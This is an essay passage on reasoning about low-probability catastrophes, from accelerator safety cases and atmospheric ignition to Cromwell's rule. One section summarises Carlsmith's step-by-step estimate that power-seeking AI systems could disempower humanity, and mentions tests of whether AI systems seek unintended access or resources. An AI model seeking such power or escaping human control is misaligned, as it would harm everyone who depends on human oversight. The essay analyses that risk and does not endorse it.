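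If the figure was real, it implied an expected loss of about 800 lives in a world of 2.4 billion people. But nobody has published a calculation behind it, so no one else can check it. Bethe told Horgan that Compton hadn't seen his calculations or Konopinski's, which might explain why Compton was still worried. Bethe's denial has far better support, but it is a claim about chance, and someone who accepts it can still have a very small credence that the physicists made a mistake.

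### Possible and plausible

People who say that a catastrophe is possible may mean that it is logically possible, physically possible or plausible. It is logically possible that every asteroid will turn toward the Earth tomorrow, because the description contains no contradiction, but it is physically impossible because no force could make them do it. It is physically possible that an undiscovered comet will hit the Earth next month, but nobody has evidence that one is coming. In early February 2025, an impact by the asteroid 2024 YR4 in 2032 was plausible, because astronomers had specific evidence that it might happen.

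Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that precaution requires a "real possibility" in roughly this last sense. On this view, a worse catastrophe calls for less evidence, but the evidence must still meet a minimum standard. The fear that 5G phone masts will cause mass illness lacks a credible scientific basis, so assuming more victims wouldn't justify precaution. According to Hopster, a solid understanding of the mechanism, independent lines of evidence, expert agreement and historical precedents all help to meet this standard. The collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet meets it. The collapse could eventually raise the sea by about 3.3 metres, and scientists know a good deal about how it would happen, though they can't say when it would start.

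Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, similarly distinguishes catastrophic risks whose probability is merely above zero from those whose probability is high enough to matter for policy. He makes this distinction because, if we describe how bad an event might be with a bell curve, the curve never quite reaches zero, so every event has some probability of being a global catastrophe.

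Hopster admits that the boundary of a real possibility is vague. Treating it as a line below which risks don't count would bring back the earlier problems with ignoring small probabilities. The test works better for deciding which fears deserve a proper estimate. It would be a mistake to act on a fear just because it passes the test. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, quotes a version of the precautionary principle that applies whenever there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" for a catastrophe. Gravity provides such a mechanism for asteroid impacts, but what to do about a particular asteroid still depends on its orbit.

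### The dropped pencil

If no probability is exactly zero, dropping a pencil has some probability of destroying the world. The loss would be so large that the threshold formula may seem to imply that nobody should ever drop one.

The formula depends on how much an action changes the probability of catastrophe. If that probability is p₁ when you drop the pencil and p₀ when you hold on to it, dropping it adds an expected loss of (p₁ − p₀)L, which can be zero even when neither probability is. Without a mechanism, we have no more reason to think that dropping the pencil would cause a disaster than that it would prevent one.

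A reader commenting on Schneier's *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009) mocked this reply by supplying a mechanism, the theory of the "pencilet", in which all matter would naturally turn into a pencil and the danger begins when somebody drops one fast enough. The joke is partly fair, because anyone can invent a mechanism, but once someone has stated it, we can look for evidence. Pencils fall off desks every day and have gone down with crashing aircraft, and what they hit has never turned into a pencil.

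This doesn't prove that p₁ and p₀ are equal, and if L is large enough, even a tiny difference would matter. But someone who can't tell whether the difference is positive or negative can't use it to decide what to do. Teller's question about the air was different because physicists had a reason from the start to think that testing the bomb was more dangerous than not testing it. They knew that fusing nitrogen releases energy and that the bomb would be hotter than anything that had ever existed on the Earth's surface.

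### When to believe that something can't happen

Physicists had worried about nuclear explosions before the war as well. A 1940 article in Scientific American reassured readers that experiments with uranium would not blow up New York. French physicists had started a chain reaction in a mass of uranium under water, but the neutrons were moving too fast to split many more atoms, and the reaction died out. Most scientists thought such reactions would probably die out in general, but the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945.

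Sandberg's *Don't Worry* uses this article to explain when evidence that something doesn't happen under known conditions is a good reason to think it can't happen at all. The inference is sound only if the conditions can't be changed, the result extends smoothly to new conditions, or the impossibility is relevant to the danger. The 1940 argument failed because engineers could build a reactor by slowing the neutrons down, or a bomb by using a material that fast neutrons split.

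Sandberg joins the conditions with "or", but relevance seems necessary in every case. His example is the argument that AI is safe because it will always make things up. People make things up too and can still be dangerous, so the argument doesn't establish safety even if its premise is true.

The case against igniting the atmosphere is much better grounded. It rests on calculations of energy gains and losses at every temperature, not on the air having survived every explosion so far. The calculations included temperatures far higher than any bomb reaches, so they would still apply to a larger bomb. The conclusion depended on the composition of the air, which a bomb can't change much.

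In another post on the same blog, Sandberg recommends working backwards from the catastrophe to the conditions it would need, since this can rule out many routes at once. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory did this for nuclear explosions. They found that igniting the oceans would take about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as seawater contains, and even then a bomb of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever tested released about 50 megatons. This is more reassuring than a bare statement that the oceans won't burn, because other people can check the amount of deuterium in seawater.

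### Estimates with many steps

When experts dispute the mechanism, people often divide it into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps. If a catastrophe requires six steps, and each has a probability of 80 per cent given that the earlier ones have happened, the probability of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. This calculation is a useful check because a detailed story in which every step sounds likely can easily seem more probable than it is.

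The best-known example for AI is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he made public in April 2021. It concerns systems that can make plans, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at important tasks. Carlsmith divides the risk into steps and gives each one a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
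| --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building ones that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of those in use seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until practically all of humanity has lost power | 40% |
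| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Quite small changes to the individual probabilities can produce a revision of this size. The product doubles if both 65s rise to 75, the 80 to 92 and both 40s to 46.

The steps also show which disagreements most affect the total. The forecasts described earlier underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to raise the first probability in the table. But raising it from 65 to 95 per cent would bring the total only to about 7.5 per cent, while raising both 40 per cent probabilities to 80 per cent would bring it to about 20 per cent.

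Multiplying can mislead when the steps depend on one another. Suppose someone gives half her credence to a pessimistic view on which each of six steps has a probability of 95 per cent, and half to an optimistic view on which each has a probability of 65 per cent. Her probability for any single step is 80 per cent, and multiplying six of these gives 26 per cent. But her probability for all six is the average of 0.95⁶ and 0.65⁶, which is 41 per cent. If the early steps happen, that is evidence for the pessimistic view, so she should then think the later ones more likely. Carlsmith avoids this error in principle by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps, but it's hard to imagine fully that five alarming things have already happened. Dependence can also make later steps less likely, since an early disaster might frighten people into preventing the rest.

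A chain of steps also describes only one route to a catastrophe. Carlsmith's figure, for example, doesn't include people deliberately using AI to kill on a huge scale, so it isn't an estimate of all catastrophic risk from AI. If there were three independent routes to the same catastrophe, each with a probability of 26 per cent, the probability of at least one occurring would be 60 per cent.

Analysts can also get almost any answer, without any new evidence, by choosing what to divide up. A pessimist could list six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, give each a probability of 80 per cent, and conclude that the probability of disaster is 74 per cent. A sceptic could split one step into ten, give each a cautious 95 per cent, and reduce the probability of that step to 60 per cent.

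The value of dividing a mechanism into steps depends on whether people can investigate each step separately. Researchers can already test part of Carlsmith's argument by checking whether AI systems seek access or resources that nobody meant them to have, although people with different theories may interpret the results differently. Testing whether such behaviour could grow until humanity lost control is much harder, and Carlsmith's estimate of 40 per cent for that step rests on argument alone.

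## Allowing for errors in a safety argument

When physicists calculate that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion, that is its probability if their reasoning is sound. Ord and colleagues argue that when a calculated probability is this small, the chance of a serious mistake in the argument can matter more than the calculated figure.

Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

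P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The physicists' calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. Suppose also that one in a thousand arguments as good as theirs is seriously flawed, and that if theirs is, the probability of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the physicists' figure. If they had concluded that the catastrophe was impossible, the total would still be one in a million.

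*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Scott Alexander, 2010) similarly distinguishes the confidence an argument gives its conclusion from the lower confidence a person should have after allowing for flaws in the argument.

For most risks the correction is too small to matter. With the same two error terms, an estimate of 10 per cent changes by about a hundredth of a percentage point. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire also matters little, but the same extra chance of an accident that would kill a billion people adds an expected 1,000 deaths.

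### Theory, model and calculation

An argument about a physical hazard can fail in its theory, model or calculation, the three parts that the asteroid example separated. Ord and colleagues therefore break P(A) into the probabilities that the theory is good enough for the purpose, that the model is good enough given the theory, and that the calculation is correct. If each were 99.9 per cent, the argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of failing.

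Their example of a theory failure is Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth. In the nineteenth century Kelvin calculated how long a molten planet would take to cool to its present state, and got 20 to 40 million years. The true age is about 4.5 billion. Kelvin's model left out radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside, because nobody yet knew about it. But in 1895, before that heating was known, his former assistant John Perry pointed out that the Earth could be vastly older if heat moved more easily through its interior than Kelvin had assumed. Geophysicists now think this assumption was the bigger mistake, and Kelvin could have corrected it without any new physics.

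On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers at Los Alamos were some of the best nuclear physicists in the world, and they knew that a mistake could kill people. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction. Fast neutrons broke up lithium-7, which made up much of the bomb's lithium, and produced tritium, a fuel for fusion. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

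Calculation errors can be very simple. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another required metric ones.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues roughly estimate P(not A) from the rate at which journals retract published papers. In a 2007 study of a biomedical research database, Cokol and colleagues found about 6 retractions per 100,000 papers. They estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues conclude that a value of 1 in 1,000 for P(not A) is, if anything, optimistic.

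This is very loose evidence about physics. Biomedical researchers work with messier data, and some retractions are for misconduct, though 62 per cent of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for honest errors. Journals also leave many wrong papers in print, so serious flaws must be more common than retractions. But few biomedical papers get as much hostile attention as a report on whether a machine could destroy the planet. One in a thousand is a reasonable starting estimate, but nobody has measured the failure rate of safety arguments in physics.

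### Fears about particle accelerators

Particle accelerators are a good test of the method because physicists have published detailed arguments for their safety, and other people have found mistakes in those arguments. The dispute over safety began in 1999 with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. It resumed in 2008 over the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

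Critics feared three kinds of accident. A collision might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. If it were stable and negatively charged, it could attract nuclei and convert them, growing until it consumed the Earth. A collision might also trigger vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, and a bubble of a lower state would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its way. Finally, if space has extra dimensions of the right size, the LHC could produce microscopic black holes, which might swallow the planet if they didn't evaporate.

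The usual reply, known as the cosmic-ray argument, is that particles from space have been hitting the Earth since it formed, some with far more energy than any accelerator can reach. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that more than 3 × 10^22 of them had arrived with enough energy to match an LHC collision. CERN expected about 10^17 collisions in each of the LHC's two largest detectors, so cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times on the Earth alone.

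This argument depends much less on disputed theory than a direct calculation does. In April 2008 Ord objected in *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, a post on the blog Practical Ethics, that the safety calculations relied on the theories the LHC was built to test. Physicists already knew that those theories were incomplete, because relativity and quantum mechanics don't fit together. In *Talking About LHC Safety*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2008) answered that the cosmic-ray argument doesn't assume we understand physics at high energies, because similar collisions have already happened in nature, whatever their effects.

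The comparison isn't exact, though. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, anything it creates flies onward at nearly the speed of light. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the products may be almost at rest. A dangerous particle might therefore pass harmlessly through the Earth if a cosmic ray created it, but stay if a collider did.

### An estimate with 30 steps

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, closed this gap for strangelets by considering head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. If such collisions made slow strangelets, the strangelets would drift through the gas between stars, end up inside new stars and blow them apart. Astronomers see far too few exploding stars for this to happen often. Dar and colleagues concluded that the probability of RHIC making a dangerous strangelet was below 2 in a billion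 per year, and their result became an important part of Brookhaven's safety case.

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' reasoning, such as estimating how much lead there is in high-energy cosmic rays and what share of collisions in space are nearly head-on. If each step had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the argument's final figure.

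The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found that they had also misinterpreted their own result. They wrote that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. But at 2 in a billion per year, the expected number of catastrophes over that time is one, so their limit allows a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth. Over RHIC's planned ten years, it allows up to 120 expected deaths in a population of 6 billion. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, but the threshold formula does that too, and it's hard to see how else to compare a small chance of a huge loss with a small loss that is certain.

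Kent made clear that 120 is an upper limit, not an estimate. The evidence from the stars shows only that the risk is below a certain level, and if current theory is right, the risk is zero.

Brookhaven's own reviewers had also been too quick to reassure people. In the first draft of their report, they wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error", a remark they removed after Kent objected. The revised version, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, relies mainly on theory. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last long enough to do harm, those lumps to be negatively charged, and RHIC to be able to make them. The review gives reasons for thinking each of these unlikely.

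### A flawed correction of a flaw

Five years after RHIC started running, Tegmark and Bostrom's *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) pointed out a selection effect in the cosmic-ray argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, and this would be true even if such disasters were frequent. The Earth's survival is therefore poor evidence that they are rare.

They looked for evidence without this defect. The other planets and many very old stars still exist, which limits how often strangelets and black holes destroy planets and stars. Vacuum decay is harder to rule out, because it travels at the speed of light and nobody would see it coming. To estimate how often it could occur, they used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would have lasted that long, and most observers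 would live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded that natural catastrophes of these kinds strike a given planet less than once in a billion years. They put the annual risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion, because Jaffe and colleagues had suggested that such catastrophes would occur naturally at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would cause them.

Then Kent found what he called a "fundamental error" in the correction. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, he showed that the date is informative only about catastrophes that would also have stopped the planet from forming. A strangelet passing through the region beforehand wouldn't have stopped it. In their revised paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and rely on the date only for vacuum decay. Kent also objected that, on Jaffe and colleagues' most cautious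 assumptions, natural catastrophes would outnumber those caused by the accelerator by only 10 to 1, which would make the limit 1 in 10 billion.

The original argument was unsound, but its conclusion was more or less right. Jaffe and colleagues had estimated that 10^47 comparable natural collisions had taken place near enough to affect us, while 2 × 10^11 were planned at RHIC. They therefore put the probability of RHIC causing vacuum decay below 2 in 10^36. Their argument assumed at most one natural disaster in 10 billion years, whereas Tegmark and Bostrom's limit allows about ten. By a rough calculation, that raises the upper limit on the probability for RHIC to about 2 in 10^35.

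### Layers of argument about black holes

*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) presents a safety case for the LHC that doesn't depend on any single argument. It begins with the standard view that a microscopic black hole would decay in about 10^-27 seconds, because any object that colliding quarks can create should be able to turn back into ordinary particles.

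But nobody had ever observed a black hole evaporating, so they next supposed that the prediction of evaporation was wrong and the black holes were stable. Most would then carry an electric charge from the quarks that made them. Physicists understand well how charged objects slow down in matter. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, and both have lasted for billions of years.

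That leaves black holes that are stable but have lost their charge. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory that would allow this, but they accepted that current knowledge didn't strictly rule it out, so they assumed it too for the sake of argument. How fast such a black hole would grow depends on the distance at which gravity begins to behave as if there were extra dimensions. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth wouldn't grow to a dangerous size before the Sun died. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have consumed white dwarfs and neutron stars (very dense dead stars) long ago, but astronomers still observe these stars. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every distance. Where they were unsure, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

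In his legal assessment *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Eric Johnson notes that CERN's main safety argument shifted from black hole evaporation in 2003 to dense stars in 2008, where it depends on eight white dwarfs. The shift is a fair reason to ask how confident physicists should have been in 2003. The later argument is much stronger, though, because it holds even if black holes don't evaporate.

### How reliable the LHC argument had to be

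Ord and colleagues praised this approach but denied that it settled the matter. Suppose society would accept at most l expected deaths from running the LHC. The Earth had about 6.5 billion people at the time, so the part of the risk that comes from a flawed argument must satisfy

P(X | not A) × P(not A) ≤ l / 6.5 billion.

For example, they set l at 1,000 and supposed that only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality has a serious flaw. Then P(X | not A) must be below about 0.15 per cent, or 1 in 650. They thought it too bold to assume so low a figure without a substantive argument. The table gives the highest acceptable value of P(X | not A) under these and other assumptions.

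| Acceptable expected deaths | If 1 argument in 1,000 fails | If 1 in 10,000 fails | If 1 in a million fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 650 | 1 in 6.5 |
| 10 | 1 in 650,000 | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 650 |
| 1 | 1 in 6.5 million | 1 in 650,000 | 1 in 6,500 |

A limit of 1,000 deaths is generous, since Kent guessed that most people would accept fewer than about ten. He noted that British rules on nuclear waste set a target of less than one in a million per year for the risk of an accident that kills a handful of people. Applied consistently to the whole of humanity, that standard would require a risk below about 1 in 10^15 per year, even without counting future generations. If one argument in a thousand fails, P(X | not A) would have to be below 1 in a trillion to meet it.

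### Whether doubt always raises the estimate

Doubt about an argument could in principle make a catastrophe look less likely instead of more. Rearranging the formula shows when:

P(X) − P(X | A) = P(not A) × [P(X | not A) − P(X | A)].

Doubt about a safety argument raises the estimated probability of a catastrophe only if the catastrophe is more probable when the argument fails than when it is sound. Ord and colleagues reply that if P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe when the argument is sound, is one in a billion, practically any value of P(X | not A), the probability when it fails, will be higher. For the same reason, doubt lowers an estimate that is very close to certainty.

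Their reply works for a best estimate but not always for an upper limit. If the supernova argument by Dar and colleagues is correct, the annual risk is below 2 in a billion. A physicist who already puts the risk at 1 in a trillion on theoretical grounds would lose some reassurance if she learned that the argument contains a mistake, but she would have no reason to raise her estimate above 2 in a billion. Ord and colleagues compare the 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake directly with the 2 in a billion, which shows that the argument can't establish so low a limit by itself, but not that the risk is higher.

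### The probability of disaster if the argument fails

So the dispute depends on P(X | not A), and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is. You can think of it as the probability you would give to a catastrophe if you learned that a safety argument contains a serious mistake, but not what the mistake is. It would depend on your other evidence, such as whether anyone can describe a mechanism and what has happened in similar experiments.

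For strangelets, there is much other evidence. Jaffe and colleagues point out that the assumptions critics need to defeat the cosmic-ray argument wouldn't make dangerous strangelets any more likely. For example, the supernova argument fails if strangelets decay before they reach a star, but RHIC still couldn't make a dangerous one unless all four conditions were met. If someone gave each condition a probability of 1 in 100 and treated them as independent, the probability of meeting all four would be 1 in 100 million. The conditions aren't independent, because they all depend on the same imperfectly understood theory of quarks. The probability should therefore be higher, perhaps much higher, but anyone who put it at 1 in 1,000 would need to justify that figure.

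Many mistakes also make no difference to the conclusion. For example, Kent's paper on careless risk assessment doubled one of Brookhaven's figures, and the error remained for twelve years until Johnson queried it. Ord and colleagues made another such mistake in the 2008 version of their paper, where they print P(X | A) in one place but must mean P(X | not A).

A wide safety margin also helps. Castle Bravo's designers were wrong by a factor of two to four. The 1946 calculation about igniting the atmosphere had a margin of only 1.6 on its worst assumptions. An error as large as Castle Bravo's would have overturned it if that margin had rested on less extreme assumptions. The same error would make no practical difference to a risk limit of 2 in 10^36.

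Ord's estimate for the LHC seems too high in this light. Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, an article on a 2008 conference in Oxford, includes a correction in which Ord puts the overall probability of disaster between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. If one argument in a thousand fails, P(X | not A) would have to lie between 0.1 and 10 per cent. At the upper end, one in ten seriously flawed arguments for a collider's safety would be about a machine that destroys the Earth. Nothing in the history of physics suggests so high a rate. But the physicists who declared the LHC safe didn't offer a figure for P(X | not A), so Ord was right that they had left a gap.

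### Objections from physicists

At the same conference, Michelangelo Mangano objected that anyone could attach a one-in-a-thousand chance of error to any activity. Ord answered that the method is only for experiments that could threaten humanity's survival, but he couldn't think of another example when the reporter asked for one.

That concession is unnecessary, because the formula applies to everything. It just doesn't count against actions like dropping a pencil, which have no plausible way of causing a catastrophe. Carroll compared worrying about the LHC to refusing to open a jar of tomato sauce in case it contains a virus that will wipe out humanity. But people open jars of sauce every day, and their experience would still be reassuring if a theoretical argument for the safety of sauce turned out to be wrong. For the LHC, the same reassurance has to come from cosmic rays, so it matters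 a great deal whether the comparison with them is sound.

In *Better safe than sorry*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson jokingly demanded that CERN switch the LHC on at once and keep it running until someone had proved it safe to turn off, because aliens might enslave us for not having found the Higgs boson. He explained to readers that critics should compare the probability of destruction if the LHC runs with the probability if it doesn't, since physicists might learn something from it that saves us. He agreed that running it made immediate destruction more likely, but had no idea which choice made the end of civilisation by 2100 more likely. That's a good reason not to look at P(X) alone, but it would be a better defence of the LHC if someone could say how its discoveries were likely to avert a disaster.

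Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, rejects the whole approach. He thinks probabilities are reliable only when they rest on sound principles and observed frequencies, and that it would be "folly" to act on subjective ones. He is right that "you never know" is no argument for closing a collider. But nobody has observed how often colliders destroy planets, so his rule would stop us from calling the risk either small or large.

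Ord and colleagues also consider whether their argument defeats itself, since it might contain an error too. Suppose there's a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that people should take a calculated probability of one in a billion at face value. There is still a 10 per cent chance that the right figure is one in a million, which makes the average about one in 10 million. So even with this much doubt about the method, the estimate rises a hundredfold. Doubt about the value they chose for P(X | not A) is more damaging, because the result is directly proportional to that value.

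Ord and Sandberg have drawn different lessons for policy. Reason's reporter understood Ord to conclude that CERN should not switch on the LHC. Anders Sandberg, on Wikipedia's talk page about the safety of collision experiments, said that he and his co-authors were criticising how physicists had assessed the risk, not arguing that it was significant. In a blog post of October 2008 he conceded that once tiny probabilities matter, we no longer have a rational way to tell which barely possible dangers we can ignore.

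The LHC has since run for years, and its detectors have found no sign of microscopic black holes. The Earth's survival is weak evidence that the collider is safe, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave. The failure to find black holes is better evidence, because physicists could have detected harmless ones and survived to report them.

### How to make an argument more reliable

The most effective remedy is a second argument that would still hold if the first one failed. If two arguments are independent and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. As the table shows, that would allow P(X | not A) to be 1,000 times higher. But if both rely on an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least 1 in 10,000, and a third argument that makes the same assumption won't bring it below that. Kent warned that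 this is a problem for accelerators, because the cosmic-ray arguments themselves use theory to predict how strangelets would behave.

A shared assumption occasionally helps a safety argument. Ellis and colleagues note that black holes would lose their charge by a process very similar to evaporation. If physicists are wrong about evaporation, they are probably wrong about the loss of charge as well. The black holes would then stay charged, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun would be evidence against any danger from them.

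Replication works best against calculation errors. People who repeat a calculation independently are unlikely to make the same mistake, but they may well reproduce a bad model if they start from the same description of the problem. For example, another Los Alamos team that also ignored lithium-7 would have confirmed the mistaken yield prediction for Castle Bravo.

Testing predictions about smaller or more frequent events can expose errors in the model and sometimes in the theory. Small asteroid impacts, for example, can be used to test estimates of large ones. Ellis and colleagues proposed a similar test for strangelets. They argued that the LHC's collisions between lead nuclei would be so hot, at more than a trillion degrees, that a strangelet was about as likely to form as an ice cube in a furnace. Measurements at RHIC fitted this account, and Ellis and colleagues promised to check it in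 one of the first analyses of the LHC's lead collisions, which would need only a thousand collisions. Physicists could therefore discover that an important assumption was wrong after a tiny fraction of the planned programme. The test helps only if the first thousand collisions are safe, but it greatly reduces how much people have to take on trust.

Finally, Ord and colleagues recommend appointing a "red team" to argue that the experiment is dangerous, while a "blue team" tries to assess the risk objectively. The teams then criticise each other's work and revise their estimates over several rounds. This is meant to counter people's tendency to find the answer they hope for. Four of the five people who wrote CERN's 2008 safety review worked at CERN. They may still have been right, but they had less reason than an outsider to keep looking for flaws once the answer was reassuring. Kent wanted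 experts with no stake in the experiment to take part, and everyone to agree on an acceptable level of risk well before the machine was ready. A red team made up entirely of particle physicists would still share most of the blue team's theories, so it would be better at finding a missing reaction than a mistake made by the whole field.

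## Why few claims deserve a probability of exactly zero or one

One reason not to put the probability of a catastrophe at exactly zero is that a safety argument may be flawed. Another is that no evidence can change the mind of someone who starts at zero, even if all her arguments are sound.

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised people to reserve priors of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and logical truths. He called this Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley would give a small probability, perhaps one in a million, to the moon being made of green cheese, because a prior of zero would stay at zero even if astronauts brought back samples of the cheese.

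The proof takes one line. If P(H) = 0, then by Bayes' theorem

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × 0 / P(E) = 0

for any evidence E whose own probability was above zero. (A prior of 1 is just as rigid, because it gives the opposite hypothesis a prior of 0.)

A few strong observations can raise a prior of one in a million to a high probability. Suppose six observations are each ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it's false, and their errors are independent. Together they multiply the prior odds of 1 to 999,999 by a million, which makes the odds almost exactly even. A seventh such observation would raise the probability to 91 per cent. Someone who started at zero would still be at zero after any number of these observations.

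Few people would deliberately assign a catastrophe a probability of zero, but they can easily do so by leaving a possibility out of a model. Castle Bravo's designers left out the reaction in lithium-7, so their calculation gave it zero probability of adding to the yield. The explosion still changed their minds, because people can discard a model. They can also prepare for such surprises by reserving some probability for things they haven't thought of.

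### How far away zero is

One in a million looks very close to zero. Yudkowsky (2008), in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, recommends a scale on which it doesn't. On this scale, a probability P becomes

10 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P)),

which is its log-odds in decibels. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 10 always adds 10 decibels, so the distance between two credences is the amount of evidence needed to get from one to the other.

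| Probability | Odds | Log-odds (rounded) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | 1 to 999,999 | −60 decibels |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −20 decibels |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 decibels |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | +20 decibels |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | +30 decibels |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 to 1 | +60 decibels |

Moving from a probability of 0.9999 to 0.99999 takes more than 500 times as much evidence, in decibels, as moving from 0.502 to 0.503, even though the second change in probability is about eleven times larger. Decibels measure log odds, and on that scale zero lies at minus infinity and one at plus infinity, so no finite amount of evidence can move anyone to either.

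A single observation can seem to cover the whole distance. Suppose a stranger picks one of three coins at random, two of them fair and one with heads on both sides. If he tosses it and you see tails, the probability that he picked the two-headed coin drops to zero. But that assumes you are certain you saw tails. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for uncertain evidence, which averages what you would believe after each possible observation. If the light is poor and you are 99 per cent sure that the coin showed tails, you should still give the two-headed coin a probability of 0.5 per cent. (Had you been certain of heads, you would have given it 50 per cent, and 1 per cent of that is 0.5 per cent.)

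Yudkowsky would go further and stop counting 0 and 1 as probabilities, just as we don't count infinity as a real number. He admits that mathematicians would then have to rederive every theorem that relies on the probabilities of all the alternatives adding up to 1. That seems a serious drawback, and we can avoid it by keeping 1 as the total for all the alternatives, including those nobody has thought of, while refusing to assign it to any one of them.

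### Possible outcomes with probability zero

Logical truths are the standard exception to Cromwell's rule, because the probability axioms give them a probability of 1. Some people would apply the rule even to arithmetic, since anyone can make a mistake in a long sum. That is sensible advice for people doing sums, but the axioms describe someone who never makes such mistakes.

Philosophers disagree more about infinite sets of possibilities. Regularity is the requirement that every possibility have a credence above zero. John Kemeny and Abner Shimony defended it in 1955 with an argument about bets. If your credence in an outcome is zero, you should think it fair to give away a ticket that pays a dollar if the outcome occurs, even though you could lose a dollar and couldn't gain anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Bayesian Epistemology* points out that this problem is less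 serious than an ordinary Dutch book, where the loss is certain.

Suppose a dart with a perfectly sharp tip is equally likely to land anywhere on a line a metre long. The exact midpoint lies within a stretch of one centimetre, so the probability of hitting it is at most 1 in 100. It also lies within a stretch of one micrometre, so the probability is at most 1 in a million. The stretch can be made as short as we like, so the only ordinary number small enough is zero. The same reasoning applies to every point on the line, yet the dart must land on one of them.

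David Lewis and Brian Skyrms tried to defend regularity, the principle that every possibility should get a probability above zero, by using infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Timothy Williamson replied with the example of a fair coin tossed once a second forever. Call the probability that every toss lands heads x. The first toss must land heads, and so must all the later ones. The first has a probability of one half. The later tosses are also an endless run of a fair coin, starting a second later, so the probability that they all land heads should be x too. Then x = x/2, and the only solution is zero, even if infinitesimals are allowed.

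In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek compares the dispute to an arms race. If the defenders of regularity add infinitesimals to the available probabilities, their opponents can throw the dart at a line that also has infinitesimally separated points. Alexander Pruss proved that the opponents can always win, because regularity fails whenever there are more possible outcomes than available probabilities.

Hájek concludes that a reasonable person can assign probability zero to something she hasn't ruled out, and that other parts of the theory must change to allow this. The probability that the dart hit the midpoint, given that it hit the midpoint, is obviously 1, but the usual formula divides zero by zero. He would therefore treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from unconditional ones. Expected value has a similar problem. A free ticket that pays a million dollars if the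 dart hits the midpoint has an expected value of zero, the same as no ticket, but having the ticket is better because it costs nothing and might pay.

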